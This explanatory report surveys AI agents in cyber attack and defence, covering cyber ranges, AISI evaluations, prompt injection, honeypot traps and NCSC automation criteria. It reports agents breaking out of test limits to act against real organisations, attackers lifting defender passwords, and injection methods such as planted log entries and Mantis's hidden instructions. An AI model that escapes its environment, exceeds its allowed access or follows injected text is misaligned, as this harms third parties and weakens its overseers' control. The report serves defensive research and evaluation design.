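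The argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it because Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended session. A direct test would match several generations of attackers against several generations of defenders and check whether the results stayed balanced.

There is also no reason to expect models to improve equally at attack and defence. On MHBench, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but matched Opus 4.6 as a defender. That is little evidence of useful defence, since blocking all traffic stops weak and strong attackers alike, but it shows how different the two tasks can be. If new models get much better at finding ways in and only slightly better at changing the right passwords, the range will become easier for attackers.

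The test also can't distinguish a weak attacker from a strong one if every attacker scores zero because the defender has disconnected the network. Scoring the defender on keeping the network available would help.

A changing opponent also makes progress harder to measure. If an attacker wins 40 percent of its matches this year and again next year, both sides may have improved a lot, or neither may have. Organisers can tell which by also running the newest agents against an old attacker and an old defender that stay unchanged.

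Dynamic ranges are still worth building, mainly because real networks have defenders. They can expose failures that an undefended range can't, such as an agent that leaks new passwords in its logs. Nobody has yet established whether they will also stay difficult.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has seen fixed ranges quickly become easy. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, and another, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In May 2026, AISI reported that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

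AISI describes these ranges as small networks on which the attacker already has initial access, with no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for triggering alerts. The results therefore show that a model can chain many steps together, but not that it could do so while a defender was changing passwords and disconnecting machines.

AISI then built harder ranges. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a network with stronger security and no planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 and an infrastructure fault stopped the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

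Solving Zero Energy meant obtaining the credentials of a protected research network's administrator. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The agents worked out new techniques and built or repaired tools as they went, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

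This is a large improvement on the May results, though the network was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well on the virtual machines. It had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse as well.

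The most important difference from a live match is that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team or AI agent to respond to the attack. A competent defender would have plenty of time to act against an intruder that works for 15 hours, but might not notice it.

In a separate exercise, described in AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, agents looked for weaknesses in a test copy of AISI's research platform, which had the same monitoring as the real one. They found several serious flaws and chained some together to reach other users' data. One commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Nobody tried to stop the agents, so the exercise tested detection but not defence.

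Skill at breaking in may also be improving faster than skill at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52 percent on evasion, up from 51. If that pattern holds on larger networks, adding an active defender to a range like Zero Energy could make a substantial difference. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but "hardened" has no standard meaning, and AISI's network had the router mistake.

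A useful next test would rerun Zero Energy with a defending agent and simulated users, keeping everything else the same. AISI already has 23 completed undefended runs by two strong attackers, a far better baseline than the one or two undefended sessions available for most of the matches above.

### Keeping the agents inside the test

Attacking agents look for any route to their goal, and some routes may lead outside the test. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet during a cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

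AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the filters that normally block misuse. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a separate incident that month in which a model did escape its test environment and break into another organisation's working network.

These incidents show fairly clearly that the range for a match should have no internet access by default, and that its limits should work even if an agent ignores its instructions. If the agents need tools, the organiser can install them in advance or provide a restricted copy. AISI had relied partly on the models' good behaviour, and writes that it didn't revisit this decision quickly enough as the models became more capable.

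Someone also has to monitor the match as it runs and be able to block an action or stop the agents. AISI's general security monitoring caught the July activity only after some of it had happened. The organiser should also check that the task can be solved within the rules. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. Agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions.

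*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing after adding internet controls and live monitoring and changing how it designs evaluations.

Live matches need further barriers between the two sides. In one session of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to get past the defences. In other sessions, attackers that were blocked targeted the system hosting the range and the defender's machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues moved the agents to separate computers and told the attacker what was out of scope. Separate computers are the better protection, because an instruction only works if the agent follows it.

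Runs also need to be isolated from one another. During AISI's July incident, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. This was a safety problem, and it also meant that the later runs were not independent attempts at the same task. Organisers should therefore delete everything an agent leaves behind before the next run, and check the logs for information that could only have come from an earlier run.

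## When the AI agents themselves are attacked or deceived

An agent decides what to do next based on the text it has just read, and its opponent writes much of that text. A defending agent reads logs full of data that intruders sent, while an attacking agent reads whatever the target's machines return. Each side can therefore try to steer the other's agent through that text.

### Instructions hidden in data

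In prompt injection, someone places instructions in a language model's input to make it do something its operator did not ask for. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the model's interface, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants them in a web page, database or other source the model will read later. Defending agents are mainly exposed to the indirect kind, because they have to read what intruders leave behind.

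An agent that reviews failed logins reads whatever visitors typed as their usernames, because the login software records it. An attacker could type a sentence claiming to be an approved tester whom nobody needs to investigate. File names, emails, web pages and comments inside malicious programs can carry instructions in the same way. The agent can't skip this text, because it is also evidence. Evading a detector changes only its verdict, but a hijacked agent can use all the access its operator has given it.

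The operator's instructions and a hostile log entry reach the model through the same channel. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains that an agent has no structural way to keep them apart. The paper adds that marking untrusted text, or telling the model to ignore instructions inside it, makes an attack harder but does not remove the underlying weakness.

Recent models resist most prompt injections. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an attacking model that revised its attempts succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini Flash 3.6 with at most 25 queries, while an existing attack succeeded in 2. A difference of four scenarios is too small to rank the two methods. But even a 7.5 percent success rate is a problem for an agent that reads thousands of entries that an intruder can easily write.

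Resisting attacks can also make an agent less useful. *Conartist* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. An attack called StepJack succeeded only 3.5 percent of the time against GPT-5.4, but its steps were fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker might do better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to reject suspicious screens outright. It completed 41.7 percent of its legitimate tasks overall and none under the most obvious attacks. If a defending agent behaved like this, an intruder could stop it from working by planting text that looked like an attack.

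A model can also drop the suspicious text without mentioning it. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tests for this by inserting instructions into material that the model should only copy, count or pass on, then checking whether they remain in the result. An intruder might exploit this by making an incriminating log entry look like an injection, so that the agent leaves it out of its report.

Published attack rates need checking too. *Silent Failures* rescored the same runs and found that counting any use of the attacker's chosen tool gave a success rate of 21.7 percent, although only 1.2 percent of attacks had made the agent use the tool as the attacker intended. Another fault removed 91 percent of the hostile texts before the agent saw them, but each was still counted as a test, which would make an agent look safer than it is.

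### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers began to steal about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Binance's own investigation found that the attackers used one of the company's internal AI tools in the attack.

*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) traces the theft back to June, when an engineer who wanted a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold the cryptocurrency. In September, another engineer interviewed for a job at a fictitious company and downloaded an assignment containing malicious code. Binance's security software didn't detect it.

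*Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, says that on 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and the AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, opens by saying that the tool gave the attackers control of the wallets, but the article's timeline agrees with AsiaOne's.

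Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, but these three accounts don't explain how the attackers compromised it. They may have used prompt injection, used the tool through the engineer's account, or swapped it for a malicious version. Greig reports that the September download let them replace legitimate tools. The theft shows that an internal AI tool can help an intruder move from one employee's computer to another's, but it isn't evidence of a successful prompt injection. Training a model to ignore hostile text is a defence against prompt injection, but it wouldn't stop an intruder from using the tool with an employee's login.

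Binance also lost time because it had to work out how to cancel the attackers' authorisations during the theft. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance has since rebuilt the affected systems and hired a security company to review its findings.

### Protecting an agent

The first protective measure is least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises logs doesn't need a password for changing the firewall, and without one, no injected instruction can make it open the network. But an agent that responds to attacks needs some dangerous powers, and an intruder might trick it into disconnecting healthy machines. The summarising agent, if deceived, can still mislead the person who reads its summaries.

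The next measure is to separate data from instructions. In the CaMeL system, one model plans the work from the operator's request alone, while another reads the untrusted data but can't use tools. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with other defences, including PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove injected text. The table gives the results on the attacks generated for the paper.

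| Defence | Llama: attacks that succeeded | Llama: useful work done | GPT-4o mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o mini: useful work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 35% | 45% | 70% |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 35% | 12.5% | 75% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 25% | 5% | 32.5% |

CaMeL let the fewest attacks through, but with GPT-4o mini it cut useful work by more than half. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit 40 cases per setting, so with Llama, CaMeL's lead over PromptArmor may be a single case. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a newer one might lose less useful work.

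Separation is less suited to tasks such as investigating a break-in, where an agent often can't plan its next step until it has read the evidence. It also doesn't protect against false data. A forged log entry that points to the wrong machine contains no instruction but can still mislead the agent.

The next defence is an independent check by ordinary code, which can't be manipulated by persuasive text, on each action before it runs. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) combines fixed rules, human approval and taint tracking, which labels data from untrusted sources and follows it through the system. A rule could then block any command that came from an intruder's file. The paper tested these layers only with simulated model behaviour. Its one experiment with a real model, a very small one, contradicted the simulator's assumption about how obedience changes with the strength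 of an attack. Even good rules can't catch an action that is normally allowed but wrong in a particular case, such as restarting a server at a bad time.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) adds decoy tools to the agent's toolbox. Their names suggest powerful access, but the tools have no legitimate use, so an attempt to use one suggests that someone has hijacked the agent. The detector also raises an alarm when the input mentions a decoy's name. That seems risky for a security agent, because an intruder who learned the names could cause repeated false alarms by writing them into a log.

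The last measure is logging. A record of what the agent read and did, stored where the agent can't change it, lets people reconstruct a hijacking and undo the damage. It doesn't prevent anything unless someone is watching, and it can leak secrets. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacker found a new administrator password in the record of a defender's commands. To expose tampering, Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, links each entry to the previous one with a digital fingerprint. This reveals a change to any single entry, but someone able to replace the whole record could recalculate all the fingerprints.

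### Traps for attacking agents

Defenders can use the same weakness against attackers, some of whom now rely on AI for the whole operation. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model.

The traps are older than language models. Defenders set up honeypots and other fake machines, and plant canary credentials, which are false passwords or keys that raise an alarm when used. None of these has a legitimate use, so anyone who uses one is probably an intruder.

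Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese added prompt injection to such traps in a system called Mantis, which sets up fake services that look easy to break into. Once an agent exploits one, Mantis sends a reply containing instructions that are visible to the model but hidden from a human reader. These instructions either send the agent into an endless tree of fake folders or lead it to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. The second option amounts to hacking back, which raises legal and ethical problems.

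The researchers tested Mantis on three very easy Hack The Box machines, which their best attacking agent could break into about 95 percent of the time when Mantis was absent. Easy machines were a sensible choice because the agent might have failed on harder ones even without Mantis. Mantis was over 95 percent effective, and agents caught in the folders never turned back.

Those agents ran on 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the figure probably doesn't hold for current ones. Two of the three Mantis researchers have moved on to traps that need no injection. They and their new colleagues write that models and harnesses increasingly resist injected instructions.

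Newer traps rely on fake surroundings instead. AgentSnare sends an attacker to a language model that imitates a host. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), AgentSnare's developers saw no exploitation of the real target on 15 tasks with three attempts each. This is encouraging, but with only 15 tasks, the true failure rate could still be nearly 20 percent. The system in *A Gingerbread House* moves suspected attackers to an isolated copy of the real service, but the paper doesn't compare its results directly with AgentSnare's.

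A trap can look effective when another change to the network has done the work. Ghifiardi separated the two by giving an attacking agent a small web service that leaked a real key, with which anyone could export protected records. The agent, running on a model of 4 billion parameters, attacked it 20 times under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
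|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented every theft, and the canary key helped detect attackers. Ghifiardi concludes that prevention comes from hardening. That is right for this service, but once the only known leak was closed, there were no thefts left for the canary key to prevent. A fairer test would use a service with a second weakness unknown to the defender, where cutting off an attacker early could stop it from finding that weakness.

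A separate check suggests that this could work. Ghifiardi gave a scripted attacker a valid key to a service and had it log into a honeypot. The login triggered an alert that cut the attacker off, and the service refused the key about 0.3 seconds after the login began. A legitimate client on the same service completed all 100 of its requests.

However, traps have to be somewhere the attacker will go. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the leak instead of replacing it. The agent ignored them all, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. This happened in both sessions with decoys. Two sessions provide very little data, but it makes sense that an agent with a working route wouldn't explore further. In the main experiment, the agent's instructions specified where to look, so the 19 detections don't show how often an attacker would find the canary key on its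 own.

In another trial, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a canary key it found instead, and lost its access. People who know their own password have little reason to try another one they find, but an AI agent may. Ghifiardi therefore recommends reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block used in the experiments.

### Recognising the attacking model

A honeypot can also reveal what kind of attacker it has caught. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) combined planted prompts with response timing. Its test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, much faster than a person can read and type. But most of the ordinary automated attacks on the honeypot were just as fast, so timing can rule out a person without proving that a language model is involved.

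*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes traps meant to identify the model and harness an agent uses. One is a server that seems to offer valuable access keys. To get them, the agent has to state which model it uses, write some text for each request and wait while the server delays a reply. Models differ in their wording, and harnesses differ in how long they wait. Some harnesses also replace passwords with masking characters before the model sees them, so an agent that later tries to log in with those characters reveals its harness.

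Across 15 models, the method identified the correct one at least 90 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. Across four harnesses, it was right 92 percent of the time. When the researchers told six models to give false names, the names became unreliable, but the writing still gave useful clues.

These figures apply to attackers on the list of candidates. The text classifier picks the closest known model, so it would mislabel a new one. A defender could still use the method to link several attacks to the same setup, or to choose which agents to test its defences against.

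### Deception as a game of incomplete information

Placing traps is a Bayesian game because the attacker doesn't know which machines are real and the defender doesn't know how skilled the attacker is. In the 2021 CyberBattleSim experiment by Walter and colleagues, an attacker that relied on stolen credentials never took over the whole network when there were enough traps near the entry point, but the traps stayed fixed throughout.

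In *When AI Meets AI*, Li (2026) proposes a game in which both sides are AI agents that adapt. The paper is a short research proposal presented at the AAAI conference, and its planned experiments had not yet been run. Li specifies the players, their possible actions, their types (private characteristics such as the defender's budget or the attacker's skill), what they observe, the probabilities involved and their payoffs. The defender sets traps, the attacker partly observes them and acts, and both update their beliefs.

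Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defender thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an attacker is advanced. Advanced attackers avoid a crude honeypot 90 percent of the time and basic ones 40 percent. If the attacker avoids it, Bayes' rule gives

P(advanced) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49

The defender might now replace the crude honeypot with a more convincing one. In Li's design, the system looks up or calculates a strategy, and a human expert makes the final decision.

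Li hasn't yet settled the payoff formula, so the proposal can't say where to put a trap. The payoffs matter a great deal, as a simple version of the attacker's choice shows. If a machine is a trap with probability q, a real machine is worth b to the attacker and a trap costs it c, then attacking pays when

(1 − q) × b > q × c, which means q < b / (b + c)

If an attacker gains b = 10 from a real machine and loses c = 40 in a trap, it should stay away once more than 20 percent of machines are traps. If c = 1, attacking is worthwhile until about 91 percent are traps. An attacker that can start another agent for a few dollars may lose very little in a trap, so traps will deter it only if they make it lose something valuable, such as access that took months to gain.

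### Attackers that expect traps

In most tests of traps, nobody warns the attackers. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, gave the same attacking agents two prompts. One left the agent to interpret what it saw, and the other explained the known signs of three popular open-source honeypots. Across 1,544 attack reports with three models, the share of honeypots that the agents recognised rose from 19 percent with the first prompt to 97 percent with the second. They mistook the real service for a honeypot 0.7 percent of the time.

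The telltale signs appeared about equally often in both groups, so the unwarned agents saw the evidence but did not recognise it. Cordeiro and colleagues also cite an estimate that about one in five apparent industrial control devices on the internet are honeypots or otherwise anomalous. If all of those were honeypots, and both groups made equally few false alarms, about 17 percent of the devices that unwarned agents accepted as real would be honeypots. For warned agents, the figure would be under 1 percent, far below the 20 percent at which the attacker in the first example should stay away.

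Some attacking agents can already act on such suspicions. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) describes a policy that screens machines before connecting, ranks those that pass according to a limited budget, and stops if a machine starts to look fake.

A honeypot that an attacker recognises can become a liability. Cordeiro and colleagues disabled one so that it still appeared online but no longer answered properly or recorded the attack, and they changed the data that another reported. Defenders should therefore check that their honeypots respond correctly, not just that they accept connections.

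Traps may still work against a warned attacker, despite the 97 percent figure. The prompt listed signs that nearly gave away three widely studied products, and a honeypot built on a real working service would lack many of those signs. Warning attackers about traps can also help the defender. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional attackers in which those who knew there might be decoys made less progress, even when they couldn't identify them. It would be useful to repeat that study with AI agents, giving them a general warning but no list of signs.

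False credentials may work better as decoys than fake machines. An attacker can study a machine from a distance before deciding whether to interact with it, but often it can test a stolen key only by using it, and using a fake one raises the alarm. An agent can avoid these fake keys, known as canaries, by using none of the keys it finds, but then it also gives up the real ones.

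## Deciding what a defending agent may do without human approval

When an intruder logs into a honeypot, an automated defence can cut them off in under a second, before anyone has read the alert. Whether its owner should allow this depends on how much damage the agent can do when it is wrong. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can.

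An attacking agent usually gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its operator. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's view that automated tools handle such signals well, while defence often has no clear success state. For example, if a defending agent blocks an address and nothing further happens, it may have stopped an intruder, or there may never have been one.

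Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a faulty patch can take down a company's remote access, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of its business. Defending agents often broke services this way in live matches. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

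The point about signals is weakest for software repair, because an agent can test a patch against the exploit and run the program's ordinary tests before anyone installs it, and a mistake at that stage harms nobody. A clear signal can still mislead, though. If Codex had relied on the crash test alone in PatchBench, it would have wrongly reported success in 38 percent of tasks.

Attackers can't always tell whether an attack is working either. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude reported that it had stolen passwords, but they didn't work. An intruder who sees no reaction also can't tell whether the defenders have missed the intrusion or are quietly watching.

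AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with NCSC, lists three defensive uses of AI: hardening systems, improving detection and investigation, and automating the response. Chismon's argument applies most strongly to automated response. An agent can do much of the hardening, detection and investigation on copies or without changing anything, but it has to cut off an intruder on the live network.

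Even there, a person need not weigh every action. Kott (2023) points out in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* that existing security tools already stop suspicious connections and quarantine suspected malware. Nobody approves each quarantine, but somebody chose the product and its settings and has to answer for them. Chismon's post allows for this, since it includes a framework for judging which actions to automate.

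### The five criteria

NCSC's framework rates the risk of automating an action on five factors. These are reach (how many systems or people the action affects), impact (how badly it could disrupt them), criticality (how important they are), predictability (how well anyone can foresee the effects) and reversibility (how quickly and completely someone can undo them).

The table applies the criteria to three actions. The ratings are illustrative and don't come from the NCSC. Each rating shows how much risk the criterion adds, so "low" for reversibility means the action is easy to undo.

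| Criterion | Summarising threat reports | Isolating one laptop | Changing a firewall rule for a whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Low | Low | High |
| Impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Criticality | Low | Depends on the user | High |
| Predictability | Medium | Low | High |
| Reversibility | Low | Low | Medium |

Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. A summary changes nothing on the network, though it may leave out an important warning or repeat a false claim that an intruder planted. Analysts can check a sample of summaries against the original reports.

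Isolating a laptop mainly inconveniences one person, and reconnecting it is easy if the agent keeps a management connection open. How much harm this does depends on what the laptop is for. An office worker can probably manage without one for an hour, but an engineer may be using one to control a water plant. The agent therefore needs an up-to-date list of machines it must not isolate.

A company-wide firewall rule is much riskier. Companies often have old systems whose connections nobody has fully documented, so it is hard to predict what a new rule will block. Deleting the rule may take seconds, but that won't recover any orders lost in the meantime. The rule might also cut off the connection the agent needs to delete it.

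One very bad rating can be reason enough not to automate an action, so averaging the five ratings would be a mistake. Small actions can also have a large combined effect. If a faulty software update set off the same alert on 2,000 laptops, an agent with permission to isolate one laptop at a time could isolate them all. A limit of, say, five laptops an hour without approval would prevent this.

The five criteria describe the action itself, so an organisation has to weigh the cost of waiting separately. Let p be the probability that an alert is right, H the extra harm an intruder does while the agent waits for approval, and D the cost of acting on a false alert that a person would have rejected. Acting immediately is better on average when

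p × H > (1 − p) × D, which means p > D / (D + H)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder would do £20,000 of extra damage while the agent waited for human approval. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs £200, the agent should act immediately whenever the alert has more than about a 1 percent chance of being right. If a wrong firewall rule costs £500,000, the chance has to exceed 96 percent. Alerts from the malware detector in the earlier example were right 9 percent of the time, which is enough to justify isolating a laptop without approval but not changing the firewall.

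This calculation depends on a good estimate of p, which an intruder can distort by deliberately triggering false alerts. It also assumes that the person asked for approval would make the right decision.

### NATO's reference architecture

A defending agent on a battlefield may have nobody to ask for approval. According to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019), a NATO research group called IST-152, with scientists from 11 countries, designed a reference architecture for such an agent between 2016 and 2019. A reference architecture is a general design that different builders can follow.

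Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, describe an agent that defends a single vehicle, ship or drone. They assume that malware has already got in, that communications are unreliable because the enemy may be jamming them, and that the crew, if there is one, has neither the time nor the skill to respond.

The agent has five main functions: sensing, planning, acting, cooperating and learning. Kott and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that picks up malware from an infected maintenance computer. Several of the vehicle's systems have their own agents. When the malware starts to scan the vehicle's network, one agent senses that something is wrong and warns the others. The agent on the communications system then blocks any change to that system's settings, which stops the malware from hijacking a radio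 channel.

The agent plans after sensing and before acting. It proposes several responses, predicts their effects and rules out any that conflict with its goals or constraints. While it acts, it monitors the effects and adjusts the plan if something goes wrong. It then learns from the results to make better decisions. This continued learning makes it harder to know how far to trust the agent, because tests done before deployment may no longer describe how it behaves. An intruder could also try to poison the data it learns from.

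This agent hunts malware and may delete software or data to do so, whereas the machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge repaired flaws. Kott and colleagues allow such destructive actions only on the computer where the agent runs, and only within set rules of engagement. They admit that the agent could still break that computer, but they weigh this risk against the death or destruction that the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

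The design lets a human controller direct the agent when communications allow. But Kott later argued that stepping in during a fast-moving attack would probably do more harm than good, like a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears. In Kott's view, people should influence the agent beforehand, by setting its goals, choosing its training data and testing it. Once it is running, they can watch its behaviour and adjust its goals and limits.

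This argument is persuasive for a vehicle that has seconds to respond, but much less so for an office network. People did far better than the automated defenders in the two-hour attacks that Nyberg and colleagues staged. Kott and Chismon disagree less than they seem to, because Kott writes mostly about systems that no expert can reach in time, while a company can usually contact its own staff.

The agents built so far can do much less than the design describes. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) describes AICAproto21, a prototype that an international working group built in 2021. It could respond to an attack once alerted, but only in a narrow range of scenarios, and its builders left automated reasoning for later. It also had to run several software packages at once, which could be too much for the small computer on a drone.

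*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a prototype in Estonia in 2022. Six teams competed, each looking after a simulated local power grid, and three chosen at random received the agent. The researchers measured how long systems stayed up and asked the teams for their opinions. Argonne National Laboratory, which developed the prototype, says the agent helped the teams understand the attacks and advised them on what to do next, so it seems to have worked mainly as an adviser.

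Six teams are too few to show whether the agent helped. Even if the agent made no difference, there would be a 10 percent chance that the three teams with it all finished ahead of the three without it, or all behind them.

Argonne has since extended the work in a programme called Descartes. Two other NATO groups have designed agents for military core networks and plan a virtual laboratory for testing them, according to *Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents for NATO* (2023).

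### Cyber Shield

Britain plans to use defending agents on a national scale. Its Cyber Shield project would pair red agents that probe systems for weaknesses with blue agents that defend them in real time. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the agents would work across critical infrastructure, under the control of the organisations that own it.

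NCSC is developing Cyber Shield with the government's science and technology department and published an outline in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six functions that the project needs:

- reliable, explainable agents that can safely make significant changes in real time
- a secure way for different organisations' agents to cooperate
- automated discovery and mitigation of software flaws
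- sharing of what agents learn about threats, so that others can detect and contain them
- automated scanning of important British internet addresses
- rapid national measures, such as blocking malicious domains

The scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair doesn't, and the NCSC says some of the functions need significant research progress. The agents would first identify weaknesses and threats and later move towards automated repair, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

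*UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government announced £130 million for AI cyber defence in October. In May, the director of GCHQ, NCSC's parent intelligence agency, spoke of a system that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*, but the July outline gave no timeline. Five years could be too slow, given that NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

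Some of the functions are very risky to automate when judged by the five criteria. A domain is easy to unblock, but blocking the wrong one nationally could cut millions of people off from a legitimate service. Sharing warnings carries a similar risk because an intruder who plants false evidence at one organisation might cause agents at many others to block harmless systems. Sharing could also bring a large benefit, because many defenders could learn from one attack.

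The critics quoted in Computer Weekly all work for security companies and mostly welcome the idea. Michael Adjej of Illumio doubts that organisations with old equipment and slow patching can defend themselves at machine speed, and thinks public bodies may struggle with the cost. Pete Luban of AttackIQ expects the hardest part to be getting government and industry to share intelligence they trust and can act on. Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, also sees execution as the main difficulty, not just the technology.

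Michael Jepson of CybaVerse makes the more basic objection that the organisations attackers break into today typically have weak passwords, poor monitoring or badly configured systems, and that many of these aren't technical flaws an agent would flag. Jepson is probably right that many organisations should start with the basics. But agents that AISI tested found serious configuration mistakes in a copy of AISI's own research platform, so agents can help with at least some of these problems.

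### The government's trial and the research still needed

Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked what would happen to the findings if Cyber Shield scanned for flaws on a large scale. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, gives a partial answer from a smaller government trial. In weekly sessions over a month, staff from nine government organisations used frontier models to search the government's public code for vulnerabilities.

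The teams built their own tools. One team passed each project through six AI stages, each challenging the previous stage's work. This led one agent to downgrade a finding because a backup mechanism was already in place. A team member then checked every line before reporting anything. Another team ran ordinary scanners first, then had models work out whether an attacker could combine the weaknesses the scanners found.

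The trial produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. In one project that supported an important digital service, an outsider could have run their own code on the project's build system by posting a comment. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Departments already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place, so fewer than 407 were new.

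This is good evidence that models can help defenders find flaws cheaply, but it provides very little evidence about autonomous action, because the agents were reading public code and people checked the important results. The agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and every confirmed flaw still had to go through the usual patching process. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre plans a second phase with more departments and with code that isn't public.

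Chismon says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem, and in September promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence. In October, NCSC added an AI chapter to its research problem book, a collection of open questions. The two main problems in Chismon's argument are how an agent can tell whether a defensive action has worked, and how its owner can predict side effects on a network that nobody fully understands. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* argues more broadly that agents are developing faster than the technical safeguards, trust and governance needed to use them responsibly.

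### From advice to action with rollback

NCSC's interim guidance on agents, from August 2026, starts with how much autonomy an agent needs. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, summarises the guidance's three levels: the agent only makes suggestions (human-in-the-loop), it acts but a person approves each step (human-on-the-loop), or it acts alone (human-out-of-the-loop). Other writers use "on the loop" for a person who watches and can step in, so it is clearer to say exactly what the agent may do.

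A cautious organisation can move through three stages: advice, action with approval, and action with rollback. It should choose the stage separately for each type of action, so that an agent might isolate laptops without approval but only give advice about the firewall.

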